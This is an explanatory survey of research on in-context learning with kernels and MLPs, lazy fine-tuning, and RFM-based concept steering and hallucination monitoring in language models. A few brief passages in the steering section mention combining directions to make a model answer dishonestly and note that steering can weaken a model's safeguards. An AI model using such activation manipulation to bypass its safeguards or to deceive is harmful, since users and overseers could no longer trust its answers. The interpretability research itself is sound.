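When Mallinar and colleagues gave a kernel machine circulant inputs, it solved modular addition without learning any features. Fixed features might also be enough for some abilities that researchers usually credit to attention or learned representations. The best-studied case is in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. For example, if a language model is given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it will usually translate the fourth.

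Researchers can show that attention is unnecessary by removing it and training every weight, but to show that learned features are unnecessary, they have to freeze the features.

### A task with two good answers

Theorists often study in-context learning through linear regression, where the best possible predictions have exact formulas. In the version Allan Raventós and co-authors used in 2023, a task is a vector $\beta$ of $d$ numbers.

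1. Before training, the experimenter draws a pool of $T$ tasks, $\beta^{(1)},\dots,\beta^{(T)}$, from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each training sequence, the experimenter picks one task from the pool, draws random inputs $x_1,\dots,x_{L+1}$ and computes $y_i=\beta\cdot x_i$ plus noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$.
3. The model receives the first $L$ pairs and the last input, and has to predict $y_{L+1}$.

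One way to answer is to work out which task in the pool best fits the pairs. The memorising solution does this by averaging the pool's predictions, with more weight on tasks that fit better:

$$f_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\beta^{(t)}\cdot x_{L+1}}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(y_i-\beta^{(t)}\cdot x_i\big)^2\Big).$$

The generalising solution ignores the pool and runs a fresh regression on the pairs:

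$$f_{\text{gen}}=x_{L+1}^{\top}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}x_ix_i^{\top}+\varepsilon^2I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L}y_ix_i .$$

Suppose tasks are single numbers and the pool contains only $+1$ and $-1$. The memorising formula then simplifies to $\tanh(s/\varepsilon^2)\,x_{L+1}$, where $s=\sum_i x_iy_i$. Take 16 pairs from a new task, $\beta=0.5$, with noise variance $\varepsilon^2=0.25$, and suppose $\sum_i x_i^2=16$ and $s=8$. The memorising solution estimates the task as $\tanh(32)$, which is 1 to many decimal places, because $+1$ is the nearest task in the pool. The generalising solution estimates it as $8/16.25$, or 0.49.

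The memorising solution has the lowest possible average error on sequences from the pool. Training minimises only this error, so it is puzzling that trained models often handle new tasks. Raventós and co-authors found that transformers memorised small pools and generalised from large ones. In the same year, Aaditya Singh and co-authors found that transformers can acquire in-context learning and then lose it as training continues, an effect they called transience.

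### Regression and classification without attention

Most explanations of in-context learning rely on attention, which can compare the last input with each earlier one. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) gave an ordinary MLP the whole sequence as one long vector. They compared it with a transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which alternates MLPs that work across positions with MLPs that work within each position. They trained all three on a continuous stream of fresh data and compared them at equal amounts of training computation to account for differences in size, running time and efficiency.

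With enough computation, the transformer, the plain MLP and the Mixer all came close to the generalising solution on eight-dimensional regression tasks, though the transformer was slightly better at small budgets. Beyond 26 examples, however, the plain MLP did not learn in context at all and did about as well as a model that always answers zero. The Mixer also lacks attention but stayed near the optimum even for very long contexts, so the lack of attention does not explain the failure. A likely cause is that the plain MLP has separate weights for every position and must learn the same operation separately for each one, whereas the Mixer reuses weights.

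The same MLP handled longer contexts well in a classification task. Each input came from one of 2,048 clusters, and each cluster had one of 32 labels. A sequence contained eight labelled points, four from each of two clusters, and a query point from one of those clusters. A model could memorise every cluster's label or copy the label from the context. To distinguish these strategies, Tong and Pehlevan tested the models on new clusters and on old clusters with swapped labels, where memorised labels are useless. As they increased the number of clusters in training, all three kinds of model switched from memorising to learning in context, but the plain MLP needed somewhat more clusters than the others.

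MLPs did better than transformers on tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model was given five points on a circle and had to pick the one closest to a sixth. The MLP reached a given loss with less computation, and it still worked when the researchers changed the circle's radius after training, while the transformer's accuracy quickly fell. In another, the model had to find which of six points lay away from the rest. Only the MLP remained perfectly accurate when that point was further away than in training. Neither model worked on the circle task when it was trained on points in clockwise order and tested on points in random order.

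Tong and Pehlevan also tested a model whose only inputs were fixed, hand-made features, the dot products of the points' positions. It was the most efficient model on both of those tasks, where dot products give the answer almost directly. When five points lay along a line and the model had to find a sixth that lay off it, a simple readout of the same dot products failed completely, and they had to add trainable layers. Fixed features can therefore outperform learned ones, but only if they are well chosen for the task.

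The experiments used small, artificial problems with unlimited data, and Tong and Pehlevan expect transformers to do better when data are scarce. They trained every weight of their MLPs, so the results are evidence only about attention.

### Abstract rules in an MLP

Regression and classification might be too simple to need an attention mechanism. Applying an abstract rule to unfamiliar symbols is harder, and in pretrained language models it seems to involve specialised attention heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models on sequences of arbitrary tokens, with new tokens drawn for every sequence. With words in place of those tokens, a sequence might be "cat dog cat sun sea". The first three words follow the pattern ABA, so the next word should be "sun". If the sequence began "cat dog dog", the pattern would be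 ABB and the answer would be "sea".

A model could get many of these right by relying on statistical patterns, so the researchers measured its accuracy and also intervened on its internal state. They averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA sequences and, separately, over 1,000 ABB sequences made from the same tokens. Averaging leaves little trace of any particular token, so the difference between the two averages should represent the rule. On a new ABA sequence, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average at every layer. The flip rate is the share of sequences for which the model then gave exactly the answer the other rule requires. In the example, the answer would have to change from "sun" to "sea".

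With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, transformers reached a flip rate of 100%. An MLP with four blocks and no attention did the same in all five runs. The MLP also reached 100% on a task that links names to attributes, where it should predict "tall" after the sequence "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob".

The intervention is less specific in the MLP than in the transformers, where Li and Webb changed only the third token's vector. The MLP mixes all positions together, so they had to add the difference to its entire hidden state. The flip rate therefore shows that the MLP uses a representation of the rule that works for new tokens, but not that it assigns the symbol A or B to a particular token as the transformers do. Li and Webb leave open how the MLP implements the rule.

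The variety of the training data mattered far more than the architecture. Varying one aspect of the data at a time changed the flip rate in transformers as follows.

| Aspect of the training data | Low variety | High variety |
|---|---|---|
| Different training sequences | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 or more: about 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
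| Tokens that always play the same role | All: about 0% | None: 98% |

A model with a low flip rate could still be accurate on familiar data. When every token always played the same role, transformers answered ordinary test sequences almost perfectly, but those with a small vocabulary failed once the researchers reversed the roles. The MLPs failed and succeeded under conditions similar to those for the transformers. Li and Webb took most of these measurements when a model first reached 95% accuracy. Transformers with small vocabularies developed a high flip rate much later, after they had solved the task another way. This delay resembles grokking, except that accuracy was high throughout.

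The transformer needed about 20,000 training steps to reach its maximum accuracy and the MLP about 40,000, which Li and Webb describe as a modest advantage in efficiency. But steps are a poor measure of computation here, because the transformer applied about 85 million weights to each of five tokens, while the MLP applied about 17 million once per sequence. By that rough count, an MLP step took about 25 times fewer multiplications, so the MLP may have needed less computation to train.

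Li and Webb's transformers developed heads that infer the rule, but not the two kinds that apply it to new tokens. Researchers have found all of these heads in pretrained language models. The MLP's features also came from ordinary training.

### Learning in eigenvalue order

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, removed feature learning by giving the regression task to kernel machines. They also explain why the machines generalise.

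1. A kernel $K$ has eigenfunctions $\phi_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. If $z$ and $z'$ are two sequences from the training distribution, averaging over $z'$ gives
$$\mathbb E_{z'}\big[K(z,z')\,\phi_i(z')\big]=\lambda_i\,\phi_i(z).$$
Any target can be written as a weighted sum of these eigenfunctions.
2. With $n$ training sequences, kernel regression learns a fraction of about $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\zeta)$ of each component. The threshold $\zeta$ solves
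$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\zeta}+\frac{\delta}{\zeta}=n,$$
where $\delta$ is the penalty on large coefficients. More data lower the threshold. At $\zeta=0.1$, the machine has learned 91% of a component with eigenvalue 1 and only 9% of one with eigenvalue 0.01.
3. For kernels that treat all directions alike, the eigenvalues that matter here fall as the degree of the polynomial rises. The machine therefore learns simple polynomials of the sequence before complicated ones.
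4. The memorising solution contains only odd degrees. Its degree-1 part predicts with the average task in the pool. Its most important degree-3 term is proportional to $\sum_i y_i\,x_i\cdot x_{L+1}$, which estimates the task from the pairs and applies it to the last input. The terms that pull the estimate towards particular tasks in the pool have degree 5 or more, and they depend on the pool's skewness, kurtosis and higher-order statistics.
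5. A normal distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance, and its higher-order statistics (cumulants) are zero. The generalising solution, which is the best answer for normally distributed tasks, therefore lacks those extra terms. It is roughly what remains of the memorising solution after degree 3.

The pool of $+1$ and $-1$ illustrates the whole sequence. Its average task is zero, and the best degree-3 fit to the memorising solution estimates the task as $s/(L+2+\varepsilon^2)$, which is $8/18.25$ for the 16 pairs above.

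| What the machine has learned | Its estimate when the true task is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 0 |
| Up to degree 3 | 0.44 |
| The full memorising solution | 1.00 |

The kernel machine approaches the correct answer and then moves away from it, while steadily getting closer to the memorising solution. On this account, generalisation is underfitting, and it is transient because the underfitting ends. Other explanations attribute transience to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one inside the network. A kernel machine cannot form new circuits, so the effect doesn't require such competition.

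The step from falling eigenvalues to a fixed order of learning relies on approximations. Turnbull and Simon assume that the kernel gives each extra degree much less weight than the one before. They found that their predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions agreed very well with those computed numerically for four kernels, including the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network.

### Generalising from four tasks

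Exact kernel regression requires too much computation before memorisation begins, so Turnbull and Simon also used random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks with a frozen random hidden layer. Gradient descent trains only the output weights. With a pool of eight four-dimensional tasks, the error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising solution after roughly 100,000 to a million sequences. The error began to rise again after about 10 million sequences, when the network started to learn degree-5 terms.

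Raventós and co-authors had linked generalisation to the number of tasks in the pool. According to Turnbull and Simon, what matters is how closely the pool's statistics match those of a normal distribution, and a large random pool simply tends to match them better. They tested this with only four tasks in three dimensions, adjusted so that the average task was zero and the covariance was the identity matrix. Apart from rotation, there is only one such pool, the corners of a regular tetrahedron:

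$$(1,1,1),\quad(1,-1,-1),\quad(-1,1,-1),\quad(-1,-1,1).$$

The network began to generalise after about a million sequences and became almost perfectly accurate on new tasks. It still had not memorised the four tasks after nearly a billion sequences, though in theory it eventually would. The long context of $L=96$ pairs helped. With inputs of average squared length 1 and little noise, the degree-3 part recovers about $L/(L+d+1)$ of the true task. This is 96% here but only 50% in the experiment with eight tasks, where $L=5$ and $d=4$. The researchers ran the four-task experiment only once.

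The fixed features were not generic ones. Let $c$ be the sequence without its last input. Turnbull and Simon built the random features to approximate the kernel

$$K(z,z')=\Big(e^{-\lVert c-c'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-\lVert c+c'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\Big)\;x_{L+1}\cdot x'_{L+1}.$$

The last factor forces every prediction to be linear in $x_{L+1}$, like the correct answer, and the sum of exponentials removes all even-degree terms, which the target does not contain. An ordinary kernel would have to learn roughly $L^2d^2/2$ useless quadratic components before it reached degree 3, about 8,000 for 16 pairs in eight dimensions. Turnbull and Simon expect ordinary kernels to behave the same way given enough data. For now, the demonstrations show that a model can learn in context without learning features if its designer supplies suitable ones.

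### Delaying memorisation in a transformer

Turnbull and Simon also tested their theory on a model that can learn features. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers on pools of 256 eight-dimensional tasks. If memorisation depends on the pool's higher-order statistics, changing those statistics while keeping the number of tasks fixed should change when memorisation begins.

All the pools had a mean of exactly zero and an identity covariance matrix. The control pool was otherwise random. For the other pools, the researchers paired every task $\beta$ with its opposite $-\beta$, which removes skewness and all other odd-order statistics. They then adjusted the tasks numerically to reduce the fourth-order statistics, or kurtosis, to 30% of their original size in one pool and almost to zero in another. In a pool of opposite pairs, the first term that helps with memorisation has degree 7 and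 depends on the kurtosis. The same holds for the pool of $+1$ and $-1$, where the next power of $s$ in the memorising solution is $s^3$, and $s^3x_{L+1}$ has degree 7.

All the transformers first approached the generalising solution. The one with the control pool started to memorise earliest, the one with reduced kurtosis started later, and the one with almost no kurtosis was still generalising when training ended after 300,000 steps. The control pool also had some skewness, so the comparison between the two pools of opposites is cleaner.

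This is a causal test in a transformer, and the result agrees with the theory. However, it tests what drives memorisation and does not show that the transformer works like a kernel machine. The transformer could learn features and probably did, since it learned much faster than the fixed-feature models. It was trained on 19 million sequences in total, whereas random-feature networks were trained on up to 4 billion examples of a similar eight-dimensional problem. Turnbull and Simon estimate that those networks would have needed at least a hundred times more data to begin learning degree-5 terms. The experiments differed in input size and other settings, but the gap is far too large for training a language model on fixed features of this kind to be practical.

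Both the theory and the transformer test use normally distributed inputs and linear tasks. Translating a word from three examples is not a linear task, and the possible tasks in natural text do not form a pool with a known mean and covariance. Turnbull and Simon believe that generalisation is underfitting in other kinds of in-context learning too, but they do not try to show it.

### Fine-tuning as regression on fixed features

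Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but the changes may be too small to alter its features. If so, fine-tuning is lazy training that starts from the pretrained weights and relies entirely on the features learned in pretraining. Its kernel comes from the pretrained model's gradients. Because those gradients reflect what the model has already learned, this kernel can be far better than one from random weights.

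*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that earlier proofs justifying the first-order expansion behind lazy training cover very wide networks that start from random weights, while the support for pretrained language models is only empirical. The paper applies the expansion to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that keeps the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and co-authors extended the kernel theory to language models and bounded how far the kernel of LoRA can differ from that of full fine-tuning. If the two kernels are close and both kinds of training are lazy, they should produce similar models, which would help explain why LoRA works.

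Linearity also has a consequence for combining models. Subtract the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ from the weights after fine-tuning on one task to get a vector $\tau_1$, and do the same for another task to get $\tau_2$. If the output is linear in the weights, then

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2)-f(x;\theta_0)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}\tau_1+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}\tau_2 ,$$

so adding both vectors changes the output by exactly the sum of their separate effects. In a nonlinear model, the two changes can interfere. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that kernel approximations make such sums more predictable and keep the tasks better separated.

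Ordinary fine-tuning is not always linear, however. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 2023 study assumed linearity, and that this assumption failed in some of that study's own results. It also criticises earlier work for not measuring how closely fine-tuning follows the linear approximation. It achieves linearity by adding a regularisation term to training, then uses properties of the kernel to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform. This makes kernel theory useful for fine-tuning, but results from models regularised to stay linear are weak evidence about models fine-tuned without that regularisation.

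### When pretraining leaves room for new features

Whether fine-tuning is lazy may depend on decisions made before pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derived this dependence for diagonal linear networks, which give each input its own hidden unit, in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. In simplified form, the network computes $f(x)=\sum_d v_dw_dx_d$, so the coefficient on input $d$ is the product of a first-layer weight $w_d$ and an output weight $v_d$. They pretrained the network on one task, reset its output weights to a small value and fine-tuned it on another.

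Many sets of coefficients fit a small fine-tuning dataset equally well, and the theory says which set gradient descent will find. It is the one with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty on each coefficient $b_d$ depends on

$$r_d=\frac{|b_d|}{(1+\lambda)\,|p_d|}.$$

Here $p_d$ is the coefficient that the network learned for the same input in pretraining, and $\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. It is positive if the first layer started with larger weights than the output layer and negative if it started with smaller ones. (This formula assumes that the initial weights are very small overall and that the output weights are reset to zero.)

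When $r_d$ is small, fine-tuning is lazy and uses the pretrained features. The penalty is roughly proportional to $b_d^2/|p_d|$. Squaring $b_d$ favours many moderate coefficients, and dividing by $|p_d|$ lowers the penalty for reusing inputs that mattered in pretraining. When $r_d$ is very large, fine-tuning is in the rich regime. The penalty is then close to proportional to $|b_d|$, which favours a few large coefficients and hardly depends on pretraining. The formulas give these values for a coefficient that ends up as large as it was in pretraining.

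| Initial balance $\lambda$ | Rise in penalty if $b_d$ grows by 1% | Fall in penalty if $p_d$ had been 1% larger |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ (large first layer) | 1.96% | 0.96% |
| $0$ (equal layers) | 1.89% | 0.89% |
| $-0.9$ (small first layer) | 1.43% | 0.43% |

A 2% rise means a squared penalty, and a 1% rise means a penalty on absolute size. As the network moves towards the absolute-size penalty, it loses its preference for pretrained inputs. Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of initial weights avoids this trade-off completely.

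The best regime for fine-tuning depends on how the new task relates to the pretraining task. If the new task depends on exactly the inputs that mattered in pretraining, the lazy network with a large first layer generalises best. If it depends on entirely different inputs, a nearly pure rich regime is better. A mixture of the two works best when the new task depends on only a few of the pretrained inputs, since the network must both reuse its features and select among them. If the initial weights are large overall, or if the new output weights are large, the network becomes lazy without favouring the pretrained inputs, and pretraining has no benefit.

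To see whether this carries over to deep networks, the researchers pretrained an image network, ResNet-18, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Starting with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory suggests, although accuracy did not rise steadily with each reduction. The network also learned features during fine-tuning, which would not happen with a fixed kernel. Its final-layer representation came to occupy fewer dimensions but stayed aligned with the pretrained representation.

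The ResNets contain nonlinear functions, normalisation and skip connections, none of which appear in the theory. Anguita and colleagues also could not control how many features the image classes shared, and they tested transformers only on modular addition. The theory resets the output weights, which suits a classifier with new classes better than a language model that keeps its vocabulary. Still, their results show that pretraining alone does not make fine-tuning lazy. Two networks can learn the same function in pretraining and still differ in how far their features change during fine-tuning, because the same coefficient can come from a large $w_d$ and a small $v_d$ or from a small $w_d$ and a large $v_d$.

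## Concept directions in language models and what they show

Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights and sometimes its features, whereas steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Researchers have used RFMs to find such vectors for hundreds of concepts, including moods and famous people. An RFM learns its features through the AGOP, so this success could look like evidence that language models acquire their concepts in the same way.

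### Concepts as directions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, which Park, Choe and Veitch analysed in 2023, a language model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Let $h$ be the activation vector for one token, and let $v$ be a concept direction of length 1. If the hypothesis is right, the number $v\cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, so researchers can use it for monitoring. They can also steer the model by replacing $h$ with

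$$h+\varepsilon v .$$

A positive $\varepsilon$ should push the output towards the concept, and a negative one should push it away.

A direction can work for reading a concept but fail for steering the model, or the reverse. A model may not use a pattern that researchers can read. For example, some models that do no arithmetic have periodic components in their number vectors. Steering can also mislead, because adding a large vector may produce activations that no ordinary text would produce. Some concepts need more than one direction, such as the months, which lie around a circle and so take at least two dimensions.

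### Finding directions with an RFM

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin published *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* in *Science* in February 2026. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, sets out the method.

1. Collect prompts that contain the concept and prompts that do not, and label them 1 and 0.
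2. Run the language model on every prompt and record the last token's activation vector after each layer.
3. For each layer, train an RFM to predict the labels from these vectors.
4. Take the top eigenvector of the RFM's AGOP as that layer's concept direction. An eigenvector can point either way, so choose the sign that gives a positive correlation with the labels.
5. To steer, add a multiple of each layer's direction to the activations at every token position. To monitor, measure the activations along one or more of the leading eigenvectors in each layer, then train a final predictor on the measurements from all the layers.

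Adding a weighted sum of two concepts' directions can steer a model towards both at once. For example, this made a model answer dishonestly in Shakespearean English.

The *Science* study covered 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists examples of each: fears (marriage, buttons), experts (medievalist), moods (boastful), favourite places (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). To find the direction for "conspiracy theorist", the researchers would use 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 that are not. When they strengthened that concept in a model that handles images and text, the model explained a famous photograph of the Earth as a conspiracy theorist would.

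Patringenaru (2026) reports in *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* that researchers tested a method for finding and steering concepts in openly available models, including Llama and DeepSeek. They could not test closed models such as Claude. The method also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor. Steering improved some narrow skills, such as translating Python code into C++, but it can also weaken a model's safeguards.

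Steering worked better for some concepts than for others. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with the same 512 concepts. They asked the steered model five questions per concept, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged whether each answer expressed the concept. With the original study's choice of token, the average score was 49.3%, with moods at 99.0% and fears at 10.3%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several steering strengths and kept the best score for each question.

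### How well the directions detect hallucinations

The 2025 version of the work includes detailed results on monitoring. HaluEval and FAVA test whether a detector can recognise hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In HaluEval-Wild, the detector must sort user queries that tend to cause hallucinations into six types. The table gives percentage accuracy. Every detector except GPT-4o used Llama 3.1 8B.

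| Detector | HaluEval | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFMs, all layers combined | 93.8 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Linear regression, all layers combined | 92.9 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Logistic regression, all layers combined | 93.5 | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| RFM, best single layer | 91.6 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Linear regression, best single layer | 92.0 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Logistic regression, best single layer | 92.8 | 57.8 | 67.9 |
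| LAT, an earlier method that reads activations | 77.3 | 54.5 | – |
| LLM-Check, which uses statistics of activations | 51.6 | 65.0 | – |
| Llama itself, prompted to judge | 60.0 | 54.3 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 65.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

On each of the three datasets, the best detector used an RFM, but it beat the best linear or logistic detector by only 0.3 points on HaluEval, 2.3 on FAVA and 1.6 on HaluEval-Wild. Results on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild varied by about four to six points between random splits of the data. HaluEval-Wild had only 50 test queries, so each answer counted for two points.

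The gap with GPT-4o is larger, but the comparison is less fair because GPT-4o was given only a prompt, while the detectors for HaluEval were trained on about 12,000 labelled examples. The results still show that Llama's activations contain far more information about hallucinations than its answers do. A simple linear detector can recover nearly all of this information, so the AGOP explains very little of the improvement.

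### Other ways to find a direction

The simplest alternative to an RFM is the mean difference, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Another is a linear probe, a linear or logistic regression trained to predict the label, whose weights are used as the direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) treats the mean difference, a linear classifier and an RFM as alternative ways to produce the same kind of unit vector.

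The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for steering. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that the mean difference between activations with and without the concept is $(3,1)$. Within each group, the coordinates vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1. With equal groups and plenty of data, linear regression divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance. This gives the direction $(\tfrac13,1)$, about 53 degrees from the mean difference.

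The two groups' averages are 1.41 standard deviations apart along the regression direction and 1.10 along the mean difference, so regression separates the groups better. But adding the regression vector mostly changes the second coordinate, while the concept mostly changes the first. Adding the mean difference reproduces the concept's effect on the activations.

An RFM can also use nonlinear patterns, but much of this advantage disappears when steering keeps only one eigenvector. If the base predictor is linear, the top eigenvector of its AGOP is the regression direction. If the concept instead depends on the product $h_1h_2$ of two independent standard normal coordinates, the gradient is $(h_2,h_1)$ and the AGOP is the identity matrix, so no direction stands out. A single vector can therefore summarise a concept well only if the concept is close to linear, in which case simpler methods should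 also do well.

### Comparing the methods at steering

Davarmanesh and colleagues compared five methods on the 512 concepts and found that the choice of token mattered more than the choice of method. All their prompts ended with the same four formatting tokens, and the original study always took activations from the third. Using the first token instead raised the RFM's score for fears from 10.3% to 74.5% but lowered its score for moods from 99.0% to 72.5%.

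They therefore chose the token separately for each layer. Half of their prompts began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and they picked whichever of the final tokens attended most to that instruction. The average scores on Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Method | Original token | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% |
| Mean difference | 42.1% | 74.4% |
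| Principal component of paired differences | 40.9% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% |

Choosing a better token raised the RFM's score by 29 points. With the token chosen by attention, the RFM scored less than 4 points higher than the mean difference, and nearly all of that lead came from the experts class, where it scored 78.6% against 61.0%. In the fears class, the mean difference scored slightly higher. Linear regression did much worse at steering than its success at detecting hallucinations might suggest. The example with two coordinates shows one possible reason.

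The choice of labels also affected the results. An instruction may affect some prompts strongly and others hardly at all. For example, "Take on the role of someone who is afraid of snakes" should change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" The researchers therefore replaced the label 1 with a measure of the chosen token's attention to the instruction. This raised the RFM to 94.8% and linear regression to 83.5%, so linear regression with graded labels did better than the RFM with the original ones.

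These results also complicate the *Science* team's observation, quoted by Patringenaru, that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". With graded labels and the original amount of data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 94.8%, while its 70-billion-parameter version scored 72.5% and the newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 83.0%. With three times as much data, the two larger models scored 84.3% and 85.9%. The apparent effect of size may therefore depend heavily on how researchers extract the directions and which steering strengths they try.

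Radhakrishnan helped to invent the RFM and is an author of this comparison, so it is not independent. The comparison also leaves out sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark from Stanford researchers, partly fills this gap. It uses a language model to generate training and test data from written descriptions of concepts, and scores methods on both detection and steering. It also compares them with prompting and fine-tuning. According to its subtitle, "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

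Together, the two comparisons suggest that an RFM would beat an SAE at steering towards a concept chosen in advance. This inference is indirect because the two benchmarks used different data and scoring. But an RFM can find a direction only for a concept someone has decided to look for, whereas an SAE needs no labels and can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Beaglehole and colleagues recount that researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in this way and adjusted it to make Claude focus on the bridge.

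### What successful steering shows about training

Steering intervenes in a transformer by adding a vector to its activations. When this reliably brings out a mood with the prompt unchanged, the later layers must be responding to that direction. This is strong evidence about how the finished model works, but it does not show that the model learned the direction through the average gradient outer product (AGOP).

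MIT News describes the RFM as using a mathematical mechanism that neural networks "implicitly use" to learn features. Even if that is right, the AGOP in these experiments is that of the RFM, a separate predictor that the researchers trained on the language model's activations with labels they supplied. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

The neural feature ansatz relates the language model's weights to a different AGOP, computed from the gradients of the model's own output. The steering recipe uses neither those gradients nor the weights, so it could work just as well in a model where the ansatz didn't hold. Steering also doesn't require an AGOP, since the mean difference uses none and finds directions that steer almost as well.

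The directions also show little about MLPs in particular, because researchers record activations after a whole layer, when the vector already combines the outputs of attention and the MLP block. In the experiments with instructions, attention seems to matter a lot, because the best tokens to use were generally those that attended most strongly to the instruction. Adding the vector may partly reproduce the effect that such an instruction has on the activations. The model would still need some representation of a fear of marriage to follow the instruction, but it could form that representation while processing the prompt, without having a fixed feature for this fear in its weights.

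Radhakrishnan and his colleagues acknowledge that they can use these directions but cannot fully explain them. Davarmanesh and colleagues write that "it remains unclear why such concept representations are emerging through training". They also consider it unexplained why a few hundred prompts are enough to find these representations.

The abstract of the Fields Institute talk *Feature learning, alignment and the linear representation hypothesis* suggests a looser connection. According to the abstract, the talk covers "some interesting behaviors of MLPs, seemingly related to LLMs", and then RFMs and steering. It does not specify the behaviours, so for now this is a claim of resemblance, the weakest of the three grades.

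### How word statistics can produce directions

Several theorists have looked for the origin of these directions in the training text. In 2024 Yibo Jiang and co-authors argued that they arise from next-word prediction and gradient descent's tendency to reach certain solutions. Research on word embeddings has produced more detailed predictions, starting from how often words occur near one another.

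Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their individual frequencies. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the matrix

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Earlier work by Karkada and other co-authors showed that embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. If eigenvector $\mu$ has eigenvalue $\lambda_\mu$ and entry $\phi_{i\mu}$ for word $i$, then coordinate $\mu$ of that word's vector is

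$$w_{i\mu}=\phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}.$$

The words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" illustrate how this can produce a concept direction. Suppose words of the same gender occur together 1.5 times as often as chance, and words of opposite gender 0.5 times as often. Suppose the corresponding factors for royal status are 1.8 and 0.2. If the gender and status factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the matrix is a sum of two parts, one for each attribute. Apart from a coordinate that is the same for all four words, the formula gives these vectors.

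| Word | Royalty coordinate | Gender coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| queen | 1.05 | −0.74 |
| man | −1.05 | 0.74 |
| woman | −1.05 | −0.74 |

The step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so gender corresponds to a direction. In 2025, Korchinski and co-authors derived this geometry for text whose word statistics depend on several weakly correlated discrete attributes.

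### Circles, timelines and maps

Karkada and colleagues extend the argument to continuous attributes such as time. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. The part of $M$ that covers the months is then circulant, like the blocks that RFMs learn in modular arithmetic, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines.

The four seasons make a small example. Let the entry of $M$ be 0.8 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and $-0.6$ for opposite ones. The eigenvalues are 1.4, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The first two belong to a sine and a cosine, which place the seasons at

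$$(0.84,0),\quad(0,0.84),\quad(-0.84,0),\quad(0,-0.84).$$

The model's representations of spring, summer, autumn and winter lie around a circle in the right order, although the model was trained only on how often the words occur together.

Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts that their representations form an open curve. The same mathematics explains how a language model can also have a direction for "later in history", which lets researchers read the year with a linear probe. Each coordinate of the curve is a wave, and a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. For evenly spaced points on a circle, the paper proves an upper bound on the best probe's squared error, and this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of waves. In word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the error for years fell at about the predicted rate.

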